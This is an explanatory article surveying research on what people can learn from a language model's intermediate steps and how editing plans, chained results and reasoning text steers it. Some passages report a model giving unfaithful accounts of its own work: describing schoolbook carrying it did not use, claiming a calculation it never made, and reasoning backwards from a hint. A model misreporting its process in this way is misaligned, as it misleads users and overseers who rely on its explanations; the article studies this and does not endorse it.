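# Steering and predicting language models from their intermediate steps

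## What an intermediate step is and what a reader might learn from it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes text (the prompt) and produces more text. On harder tasks, it usually produces intermediate steps before the answer, such as a plan, written working or the results of smaller tasks. Users can often read these steps and sometimes change them. People use them to predict what a model will do, correct it midway and explain its answers. These uses assume that readers can learn from the steps how the model reached its output, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

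### How a model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the whole text so far as input, computes one more token, adds it to the end and starts again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the procedure in one line:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Here *S*₀ is the user's prompt, *M* is the model and ⊕ means appending. Only the text carries information from one round to the next. Models store some internal values to save time, but a fresh pass over the same text would reproduce them. The paper compares this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who can add one word every ten seconds and loses all memory after each word. This person would write down useful results, do a good deal of calculation in their head, and might use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

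What happens inside *M* during a single round is much harder to describe. *M* learned its method from training on large amounts of text, not from hand-written instructions, and the method involves billions of computations for every word. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, presented tools for following some of these computations in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Even on short prompts, the tools captured only a fraction of the computations, and interpreting a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort.

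Suppose a school buys 36 blue notebooks and 59 red ones at 2 dollars each, and has a voucher for 10 dollars. Working out what it pays takes three steps: 36 + 59 = 95, 95 × 2 = 190, and 190 − 10 = 180. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does the first addition. One path in the network estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

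### What the user sees

At least five different things can appear on a user's screen as "steps".

| What the user sees | In the notebook sum | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result | "95" | A separate call that asked only for the number of notebooks |
| Plan | "Count the notebooks, multiply by the price, subtract the voucher" | The model, before it does the work |
| Reasoning text | "36 and 59 make 95. At 2 dollars each that is 190. Less 10 leaves 180." | The model, in the same generation as the answer and ahead of it |
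| Summary of reasoning text | "Worked out the total cost and applied the voucher" | Often a second model, working from the first one's reasoning text |
| Justification | "It is 180 because the notebooks cost 190 and the voucher takes off 10" | The model, after the answer |

An intermediate result is the output of a sub-task, a part of a larger task that someone has split off and given to the model in its own call, with its own prompt. When the output of one sub-task becomes input to the next, the sequence is called a chain. The term goes back to *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) and has little to do with "chain of thought", the usual name in the literature for reasoning text. Participants in the *AI Chains* study used the sub-tasks to work out what to expect of the model.

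The appearance of intermediate steps is a poor guide to what kind they are. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the tokens a model produces before its answer from the form in which a user sees them. Two of the formats they compare look like tidy numbered work, but in Plan-and-Solve the model writes a plan and carries it out within one generation, while in Least-to-Most it solves a list of sub-problems over several calls.

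Users of commercial products seldom see raw reasoning text. OpenAI has withheld it since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. The "chain of thought" that OpenAI released for its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem in geometry was a rewritten summary that two human experts had made with the help of another model. Anthropic tells developers that the visible "thinking" of its models is always a summary, and that many models return none by default. In 2025 it also said that the summary is written by a different model from the one answering. Research on reasoning text is therefore less certain to apply to these products, because a summary can omit or smooth over parts of the original.

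Reasoning text and justifications are both self-explanations, accounts that a model gives of its own answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them by their order. The model generates reasoning text first and then an answer conditioned on it, whereas it generates a justification after the answer. A justification therefore cannot have caused the answer it accompanies, though it could still be true. Reasoning text comes early enough to have affected the answer, but the order alone does not show that it did.

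### Separate calls and a single generation

Write *q* for the notebook question, *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the first two results, *a* for the answer and *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ for the prompts of three separate calls. In a strict chain,

*r*₁ = *M*(*p*₁, *q*), *r*₂ = *M*(*p*₂, *r*₁), *a* = *M*(*p*₃, *r*₂).

In a single generation,

*r*₁ = *M*(*q*), *r*₂ = *M*(*q*, *r*₁), *a* = *M*(*q*, *r*₁, *r*₂).

Suppose the user changes 95 to 96 after the first step. In the chain, the second call has no other count to use, so it returns 192 if it multiplies correctly. In the single generation, the question still contains 36 and 59. The model may continue from 96, or it may ignore the written step, add those numbers again and arrive at 190, the correct answer without the edit.

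Because each later call in the chain sees only the previous output, the first call must also pass on the price of a notebook and the value of the voucher, or the later calls cannot use them. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy this isolation loses by running the same calls with and without the original problem added to each later call. On a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, the open model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 percent without the original problem and 55.5 percent with it, while a single call solved 79.5 percent. To check whether the extra length explained the gain, they also tested three models on another set of problems, adding the original problem with its words blanked out, and this recovered none of the lost accuracy. Some chains pass on more than the previous output. Least-to-Most, for example, carries all earlier answers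 forward, so a designer has to check what each call receives to know how information moves through a chain.

Isolation also keeps unwanted influences out. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an early Claude model questions containing misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when the model wrote ordinary reasoning text, by 3.6 when it answered sub-questions in separate contexts, and by 16.0 when it used the same sub-question format within one generation. The protection therefore came from keeping the cue out of the separate calls, not from the sub-question format. In the last call, however, the model received the original question along with the sub-answers, and could still ignore any that did not fit.

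A reader who knows the route between calls still doesn't know what happens within one. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on analyzing programs that call language models, describes the awkward choice this leaves for software that tracks data. The software can stop tracking the data at the call, or it can mark the output as dependent on every input, including those the output never used. Every call also draws on what the model learned in training. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point to cases where models still predicted the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed one.

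### Four questions about a step

Discussions of whether one can "trust the reasoning" tend to run several questions together. One is whether the step affects anything. A later step has a causal dependence on an earlier one if removing or changing the earlier one changes the later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, made this into a procedure for single sentences. They delete a candidate sentence *s*<sub>c</sub>, keep everything else, and have the model write the target sentence *s*<sub>t</sub> again:

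*s*<sub>c</sub> → *s*<sub>t</sub> if and only if *M*(*q*, all steps before *s*<sub>t</sub>) ≉ *M*(*q*, the same steps without *s*<sub>c</sub>)

The sign ≉ means the two outputs differ in meaning. The candidate must not come directly before the target, because the model would then write the deleted sentence again.

One of their examples is a problem about a man who runs 60-meter sprints, where the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence in the reasoning that also gives the distance did not change the target, presumably because the number was still in the question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change it. Readers guess such links barely better than chance. The example also calls for some caution about the measure, because a deletion can change which fact the model states next without changing the final total.

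A step is faithful to the extent that it states the model's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation approximates the process and so loses something. They also reject human judgment as a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognize a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and would not need one. They worry that a judge looking at a predicted risk of reoffending could mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the actual grounds for the prediction.

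A reader may care less about the grounds for a model's answer than about what the model will do next. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer, either a person or a second model, can predict a model's answer to a changed question after seeing one answer and its explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer will then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the observer about the model, regardless of whether it was accurate about birds. Chen and colleagues measure precision as the share of changed questions on which the observer's inference matches the model's actual output, counting only questions where the explanation supports some inference.

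A predictor is well calibrated when their confidence matches how often the model does what they expect. Someone who is 60 percent sure of each prediction and right six times in ten is well calibrated, while someone who is certain every time and right nine times in ten is much more accurate but overconfident. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore asked participants for a confidence rating separate from their guess. Lim and colleagues use "trust calibration" for a related idea, whether a user's trust fits the evidence that the displayed reasoning makes visible.

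An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible and help a reader predict what a model will do. Anthropic's tracing suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, so "I carried the 1" is an unfaithful account of what it did. But the account is plausible, and a reader who believes it will correctly predict, with good reason for confidence, that the model will answer 96 for 37 + 59. The false account would matter more to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because the model's method may fail on different sums than carrying would.

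Conversely, as Chen and colleagues note, a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it. An answer can also depend causally on written steps that are not faithful. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts it again before the next calculation. On the notebook sum, it would write 105, then 200, and finish with the correct 180. Both written numbers would be necessary to reach the answer, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about both.

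### Usable insight or plausible narrative

One reason to think visible steps give usable insight is that they can help predict a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every model's own explanations improved other models' predictions of its answers. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so the benefit does not seem to come only from general good sense about the subject. However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Anthropic also found direct evidence of faithful steps when Claude had to take the square root of 0.64, because there were internal signs of the intermediate step that the reasoning text described.

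The same researchers found no sign of calculation when Claude claimed to have worked out the cosine of a large number, and when they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes produced steps by working backwards from the hint. These findings support the rival view that the steps are a plausible narrative. In *Position* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argued that treating intermediate tokens as thoughts has little concrete evidence behind it and creates false confidence. The group does not dispute that producing the tokens improves answers. It objects to the further assumption that the tokens mean to the model what they mean to the reader, which *Beyond Semantics* (2025) identifies as often overlooked. Quanta Magazine cites a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning, which shows that legible steps are not always necessary.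 The experiment does not settle whether a model that does write legible steps uses them according to their ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues, who are otherwise skeptical, allow that training on human language may push models to do so.

The two camps are partly answering different questions, one about prediction and the other about faithfulness, but they disagree over whether predictive success is evidence of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions but learn nothing true from the highlighting about the model's reasons. Predicting a model's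 answers to new questions is a stricter test than helping users make decisions, though the carrying example shows that an incorrect account can pass it for a while.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations are highly plausible and questionably faithful, but still useful in practice if people treat them as arguments to examine. Anyone can check that 36 and 59 make 95, however the model got there. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and the two positions are consistent only where the reader can check the argument. A parent can check the notebook sum, but a patient reading a model's reasons for a diagnosis usually can't check them and has to rely on the text accurately describing how the model reached it.

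## Dividing a task into sub-tasks and learning what to expect from each

A user who wants a long or complicated result from a language model can ask for it all at once or divide the work into sub-tasks. Wu and colleagues argued for dividing it in *AI Chains* (April 2022). Models of that time did poorly on jobs that needed several kinds of work, and a user who got a bad result had no obvious way to tell what to change in the prompt. To help with both problems, Wu and colleagues proposed having the model do less in each call.

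### How to build a chain

The procedure starts from a set of operations, each narrow enough for a model to do in one call. Wu and colleagues reviewed 73 existing demonstrations of language models and sorted what the models did into eight kinds of operation.

| Operation | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether "What is the square root of banana?" has an answer |
| Factual query | Give the population of Washington state |
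| Generation | Write a two-sentence horror story about breakfast |
| Ideation | List ways to fix slides with too much text |
| Information extraction | Pull the airport codes out of a travel request |
| Rewriting | Turn a first-person sentence into the third person |
| Splitting points | Turn a paragraph of feedback into a list of problems |
| Composing points | Turn a list of problems and suggestions into a paragraph |

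The designer then connects the operations through their intermediate results. Because some operations turn one item into a list and others turn a list into one item, a chain can split into parallel calls and merge again. Each call has a prompt template with labeled slots, which the software fills with earlier outputs. The software also sets the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and makes it higher for ideation than for classification. The user can run the calls one by one or run parallel ones together. Before moving on, the user can correct an output, reword a prompt and rerun that call, or add and remove steps.

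The paper's main example starts from blunt feedback on a presenter named Alex, who puts too much text on his slides, wanders from topic to topic and does not engage his audience. The task is to turn this into a friendly paragraph with concrete suggestions. Write *f* for the feedback, *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ for the three problems, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ for the suggestions on each and *v* for the finished review. The chain is then

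(*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃) = *M*(*p*<sub>split</sub>, *f*)

*s*ᵢ = *M*(*p*<sub>suggest</sub>, *d*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, 2, 3

*v* = *M*(*p*<sub>compose</sub>, *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃)

That makes five calls, with the middle three kept separate so that ideas about one problem do not influence ideas about the others. For the crowded slides, the model suggested more graphics and bullet points, and a user who dislikes bullet points can delete that suggestion before the last call. When given the whole job in one prompt, the same model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems.

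### Twenty people with and without a chain

To test whether chains helped users, Wu and colleagues recruited 20 software engineers, linguists, designers and data analysts. None were machine-learning specialists, and half had never written a prompt. Each did one task twice, once with a ready-made chain and once with a plain prompt box, and the researchers varied which came first. Some rewrote Alex's feedback, and others made at least ten English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. The flashcard chain listed types of situations, wrote English sentences for each and translated them. Both interfaces ran the same model and came with prompts the researchers knew worked reasonably well.

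| Measure | Chain | Prompt box |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me think through the task (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Gave me control (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Transparent (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Collaborative (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Result met the goal (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Reran the model without changing anything | 36% | 51% |
| Edits that refined the model's output | 77% | 41% |
| Edits that threw the output away | 18% | 45% |
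| Edits that added the user's own new text | 5% | 14% |

Two outside raters compared each participant's two results without knowing which interface had produced each one. One rater preferred the chain's result in 17 of the 20 pairs (85 percent), and the other in 16 (80 percent). Participants took a little longer with the chain, averaging 14.6 minutes against 12.4, but the difference was not statistically significant.

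The raters' preferences and the logs of what people did are better evidence than the ratings, because participants knew which interface they were rating. The transparency question also covered both whether the system was open about how it reached its result and whether the participant could roughly track its progress, so someone could agree just because they saw the boxes fill up in order.

The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the chain both showed users the steps and gave them a good way of dividing the task, which people with the prompt box had to find for themselves. Four of the ten people making flashcards used the prompt box only to translate English sentences they had written themselves. One participant who knew the division tried to reproduce it in the prompt box by putting the feedback, problems and suggestions into one long prompt, but became nervous about editing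 any of it because they couldn't tell what else would change. This suggests that separate calls helped in their own right, although it is only one person's experience.

### What users learned from the sub-tasks

Nine participants said the chain gave them a better idea of what to expect from the model. Part of the reason was that each step had a narrow role. Users know what to expect from a step that translates an English sentence into French, but an empty prompt box doesn't show them what the model does well. When they used the chain, four of the people making flashcards raised the temperature for brainstorming and lowered it for translation. Nobody did this in the prompt box, where one setting had to cover every sub-task.

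Running the same step on parallel inputs let users compare the outputs. One participant saw that the model wrote more useful sentences for "accommodation" than for "topics related to public transportation", and took this as a sign that it did better with a simple keyword. But the difference could also have come from the change of subject, or from chance, since a model at a high temperature gives different outputs from one run to the next. A better test is to shorten the second phrase to "public transportation" and run it again, which changes only the wording. Wu and colleagues report that participants made changes of this kind. Five other participants added a rewriting step, either on the individual problems or after the finished paragraph, and found that the model was better at revising sentences than paragraphs.

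Users could also inspect a single step when the final result was bad. People making flashcards often found topics unrelated to travel, such as education, in the first list and removed them before the model wrote sentences about them. One participant renamed "types of interactions" to "places where conversation might occur" and saw the change reflected in the finished cards.

All this gave the nine participants reasons to expect certain outputs, but the study did not measure whether their expectations were right. They did not have to predict an output before running a call, so they may have become better calibrated or only felt that they had.

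### Generalizing from answers the model got right

A user who has watched a step succeed still has to guess whether it will succeed on the next input. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make that guess. Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and gave a new estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments, on questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections.

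With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where people would. On new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. This means people generalize in fairly regular ways. They also seem to learn more from wrong answers, since BERT's predicted chance of a changed estimate averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

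These regular habits can still mislead. After people saw the open model Llama-2 70B work out which positions soccer players held after a series of swaps, they became more confident that it would solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. The model also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at plain arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it problems of all three kinds. The second model can do more than the first, but a larger share of its answers are wrong.

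To measure how well people's beliefs fit a model, they give each question a belief *b* between 0 and 1, set *t* = 1 if the model answers correctly and *t* = 0 if not, and calculate

score = [Σ*tb* + αΣ(1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)] / [Σ*t* + αΣ(1 − *t*)]

The weight α sets how much a wrong answer matters. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50 percent and α = 99 a threshold of 99 percent. If someone is 90 percent confident that the model will get each of two questions right, and it gets one right and one wrong, the score with α = 1 is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50. With α = 99 it is (0.9 + 9.9)/100, or about 0.11, because the wrong answer now has 99 times the weight of the right one.

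Among eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50 percent threshold, 0.569, and the worst at 99 percent, 0.379. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. But the best score at 99 percent was only 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and a gap of 0.013 from 500 sampled pairs is slight evidence that GPT-4 was worse. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so such close scores mean that people's estimated belief in those answers averaged roughly 60 percent for every model. There is stronger evidence that seeing one answer left people too confident in all eight models on the questions those models got wrong.

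The beliefs in this comparison were BERT's estimates of what people would think, and the survey did not tell people which model they were judging. All eight models are also old. Newer models would get most of these questions right, and people have had more time to learn what such models are like. A sub-task in a chain reduces how far its user has to generalize, since one list of presentation problems is much like another, but the soccer example still shows that generalizing can fail even between similar inputs.

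### Testing one step alone

A user can find out more by running the step on many inputs, as programmers do when they unit test one part of a program. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a tool for making chains, lets users test a step on their own examples without running the steps before it. It can also log every step's output during a full run, or pause the chain at a breakpoint so that the user can correct an output before the next step receives it. *Prompt Sapper* (2023) offered a similar visual tool to people who do not program.

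A few successful trials prove less than they seem to. Suppose a step gives a good output in 9 of 10 trials. A standard way to estimate the range of success rates that fit this result is the Wilson interval. With *r* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.79 ± 0.19, or roughly 60 to 98 percent, so the step could fail anywhere from 2 to 40 percent of the time. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 83 to 94 percent. Both intervals assume that the trials resemble the inputs the step will receive in use, and ten tidy, invented examples are a poor way to ensure this.

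A step's inputs also depend on the rest of the chain. Wu, Jiang and colleagues watched three designers and one developer at Google build chains for their own projects. The chains averaged five or six steps. All four participants had drafted their prompts beforehand, but most made substantial changes once they saw the steps working together. One was building a chain that wrote a story outline and then a paragraph for each point. He wanted the story to finish with "The End", so he had the model add that as the last point of the outline. The next step expanded that point into "The End The End The End." The outline step had followed his instructions, and the paragraph step worked on ordinary points, but the two failed together on this one. He removed the line from the outline and used a little ordinary code to add it to the finished story.

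A change in format can cause the same kind of trouble. If someone rewords a prompt to get better ideas, the model may start returning a numbered list that the next step can't read, instead of short phrases. A unit test will miss this if the user checks only whether the ideas are good. So it helps to test each step on real outputs from the previous step, and then run the whole chain.

### Correct steps and wrong results

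A step can also do its job correctly but leave the hard part to the next step. In a case study in *AI Chains*, Wu and colleagues used a chain to find and repair faults in charts. A chart's specification is structured text that is hard for people to read and was hard for the model, so the chain first rewrote it in plain English. It then checked the description against design rules, suggested a fix, and rewrote the specification. In one chart, the size of a circle represented a category, although size is better suited to quantities. The designer could fix this by showing the category with color, dropping the use of size, or using size for a numerical measure such as acceleration.

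On five test charts, the chain found the broken rule every time but gave a useful fix only twice. A single call did worse, reasoning correctly on at most one chart. One of the authors judged the results, and five charts are too few for precise estimates. By the same formula as above, the true rate could be anywhere from 57 to 100 percent for finding the broken rule, and from 12 to 77 percent for giving a useful fix. Repair is probably harder because several fixes obey the design rules, and the right one depends on what the chart is for, which the specification may not make clear. Seeing the correct diagnosis still helps users, because they can choose a fix themselves.

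In the paper's other case study, one step decides which step comes next. People who type with their eyes can save effort by entering abbreviations, so the chain first classifies the input. If it is shorthand such as "LTSG", the model expands it to "Let's go" or "Let's get", and if it is already a phrase, the model continues it. A misclassified input goes to the wrong operation, and doing that operation well does not help, so the user can pick among the suggestions or type more letters to narrow them down.

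Small error rates add up when every step has to be right. Suppose a chain has five steps, each right 95 percent of the time, and a mistake in one has no bearing on whether the others go wrong. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Now suppose that someone checks each output and repairs 80 percent of the errors, without spoiling any output that was already right. The error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and

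0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Checks are less useful if they also introduce errors. If they make 2 percent of correct outputs wrong, each step ends up right with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.971, and all five steps are right only about 86 percent of the time.

A single check at the end that repaired 80 percent of the faulty results would also leave about 95 percent of results correct, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.23 ≈ 0.95. So checking along the way is worth the extra work only if people find or repair more errors that way. This seems likely for the flashcards, where deleting "education" from a list of topics takes a second and saves the user from removing irrelevant French sentences later.

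The assumption of independence is doubtful when the same model runs every step. All five steps would be right on 95 percent of tasks if their errors always fell on the same difficult ones, and on 75 percent if no two errors fell on the same task. The ten-trial tests above leave a much wider range. Five steps that each passed 9 of 10 trials could form a chain that works 8 percent of the time, if every step's true rate is 60 percent, or 90 percent of the time, if every true rate is 98 percent. All five rates are unlikely to be at the same end of the interval, but testing the whole chain gives a better estimate of how often it works than multiplying rough figures for the parts.

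### When to keep parts together

Some tasks have parts that depend on one another, and handling those parts in separate steps causes errors that don't appear in any single step. The story chain from the *PromptChainer* study wrote each paragraph in a separate model call. The story began by saying that Morris hates eating flies, but its last sentence hinted that he likes them. Each paragraph could have passed a test by itself. Another user of the tool had a similar problem and added an extra input to keep track of earlier outputs by hand.

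Wu and colleagues saw the same risk in their peer-review chain. If a presenter speaks too quietly and does not engage the audience, the first problem may well explain part of the second, but separate calls for suggestions on each problem can't take that into account. The last call doesn't receive the original feedback either, so anything the first step leaves out is lost unless the user adds it back. In the mathematics tests by Bu and colleagues, accuracy collapsed when later calls similarly could not see the original problem.

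Users can also struggle to follow how a chain's intermediate results fit together, even when they can see all of them. Nine of the 20 participants in the *AI Chains* study found the chains more complex and harder to learn, although they also thought them transparent and educational. Four were unsure how changing one entry would affect the final result, an effect that was easier to see in the prompt box. In the *PromptChainer* study, one chain for a music chatbot extracted several names from each request, and it became unclear which later output belonged to which request.

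Part of the difficulty may come from working with someone else's division of the task. Fifteen of the 20 participants suggested at least one change to the chain that Wu and colleagues had given them, and 11 got one of their own changes to work. Most were much more at ease with the chains they had modified. Three preferred the prompt box for trying things out, though. The narrow steps also kept people on task, whereas five participants drifted into experiments when using the prompt box, and the researchers had to remind them of the task several times.

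### Choosing the size of a step today

The *AI Chains* and *PromptChainer* studies used a model comparable to GPT-3. People in the first study could finish their tasks without a chain, but they usually got better results with one. Advice to split up tasks continued for years. Anthropic's *Chain prompts*, an early guide for developers, warned that Claude might not consistently follow a prompt with too many instructions. By contrast, Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, describes it as particularly effective at work that takes a person hours, days or weeks, and advises developers to reconsider which instructions, tools and guardrails they still need.

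An engineer at Anthropic described how this change affected software for building complete applications. An early version had Claude Sonnet 4.5 build one feature at a time and start each session with an empty context, because the model tended to wrap up too soon as it neared what it believed was its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer dropped the restarts but kept the division into features. One model call planned the product, another built each feature, and a third tested the running application. Before each feature, the builder and the tester agreed on written criteria for when it would be finished. One part of a program for making video games had 27 criteria.

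Dividing the work cost more than leaving one agent to do everything, but it worked better. For the game maker, it cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the one made by dividing the work was playable but had some faults. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into features and had the tester check it once at the end. The engineer kept the planner because without it the model started building straight away and made a less complete application. The tester remained useful only for work near the limit of what the model could do by itself.

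This is one engineer's account of a few projects at the company that makes the model, so it doesn't establish how large a step should be in general. The engineer first cut many parts at once, got worse results and couldn't tell which parts had mattered, then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect. The method is easy to copy, since a developer with an old chain can merge two steps, run the merged version on the same inputs and compare the results. Such tests are worth repeating because, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains, the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and these go out of date as models improve.

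Smaller steps can now do harm by specifying too much. The engineer told the planner to avoid technical detail because an error there would carry over into everything built on it. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* adds that Claude will follow very specific instructions even when a change of course would be better, and that it fills the gaps in vague ones with assumptions that may not suit the task. The main worry with the early chains was that the model would fail at a step, whereas a capable model may instead carry out a badly chosen step exactly as written.

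Dividing a task still helps when it involves more text than a model can take in at once. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent saves its plan so it won't be lost if the text grows too long, then gives parts of the search to other agents. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the main benefit is that each sub-task has its own context. The lead agent decides how to divide the work, and early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 agents for simple questions. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Claude is getting better at deciding when to hand work to a fresh context.

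When the model divides the work itself, its sub-tasks may differ from one run to the next. Users then have less chance to learn what a particular step does well, the way the people making flashcards did with brainstorming and translation. They can still learn what to expect of a finished feature or document, especially if they write down beforehand what it has to do. A developer can also keep two steps separate after the model no longer needs them to be. Anthropic listed the ease of finding and fixing a problem among its reasons for chaining prompts, and that reason still applies when the model is capable. Whether it justifies the extra calls and the risk of losing context depends on how often someone will look at the intermediate result.

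## Steering the model by editing plans, intermediate results and reasoning text

Users who can see a model's intermediate steps can often change them too. Steering means changing the model's output by editing a plan, an intermediate result or reasoning text, without retraining the model. How much control users gain depends on what they edit. People in the *AI Chains* study readily made such edits, mostly to refine what the model had written.

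| What the user edits | What is certain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result | The next call receives the edited version | The model overlooks the change, or a later edit further up wipes it out |
| Plan | The agent has the edited plan before it acts | The agent skips a step or carries it out wrongly |
| Reasoning text | The model continues from the edited text | The model ignores the new sentence or reasons its way back to the old conclusion |

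### Data passed between calls

In the notebook chain, the edited count was the only one the second call could use. Most calls receive more than one number, so the edited number is only one of several that can affect the output. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that put editable text between calls to GPT-4 Turbo. Stepwise handles one small part of an analysis at a time. It lists its assumptions and intended actions, waits for corrections, then writes and runs the code for that part. Phasewise handles the whole task at once, going from assumptions about the data to a plan and then to code.

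Eighteen people who regularly analyzed data in Python did two tasks with each of the two tools and two with a chat version that they could correct only by sending another prompt. The researchers had altered the datasets so that every task contained two traps, and had checked that all three tools failed every time without help. Participants felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat version, and found it easier to step in when something went wrong. They also found it easier to verify the results, although that difference was barely statistically significant.

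Their results were not measurably better. Participants eventually solved 101 of the 108 tasks, failing one with the chat version, two with Phasewise and four with Stepwise. In 31 cases, a participant said the task was finished when a fault remained, and the experimenter had to point it out. This happened 13 times with the chat version, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because of these hints, the completion rates don't show how people would have done alone. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also caution that they measured how much control participants felt they had, and leave measuring actual control to later work.

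Changing an assumption occasionally seemed to have no effect on the output, perhaps because a small change is easy to miss in a long prompt with many instructions. Other edits were lost because, when a participant changed an early stage, the tool regenerated everything after it and overwrote any corrections already made there. Some participants then avoided editing early stages, even when the correction belonged there. With tools like these, it makes sense to finish editing the early stages before correcting the later ones.

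### Plans before execution

An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by booking a flight or changing a file. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people can edit an agent's plan, correct its actions, or both. The study assigned 248 people to four groups and gave everyone the same six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, turned each main step of its plan into a single action. Three of the six initial plans were faulty.

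The percentages below show how often the agent's actions achieved what the task required.

| What participants could change | Currency exchange (faulty plan) | Alarm (correct plan) | Trip to Japan (correct plan) | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 95 | 6 | 54 |
| Actions only | 0 | 89 | 23 | 53 |
| Plan only | 10 | 75 | 3 | 47 |
| Plan and actions | 13 | 82 | 22 | 56 |

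The currency task called for two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Participants with access to the plan could split the step, and a tutorial had shown them how, but few repaired the plan well enough to succeed. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, but some participants made it worse. In all three tasks that started with correct plans, the average plan rating fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants edited the plan.

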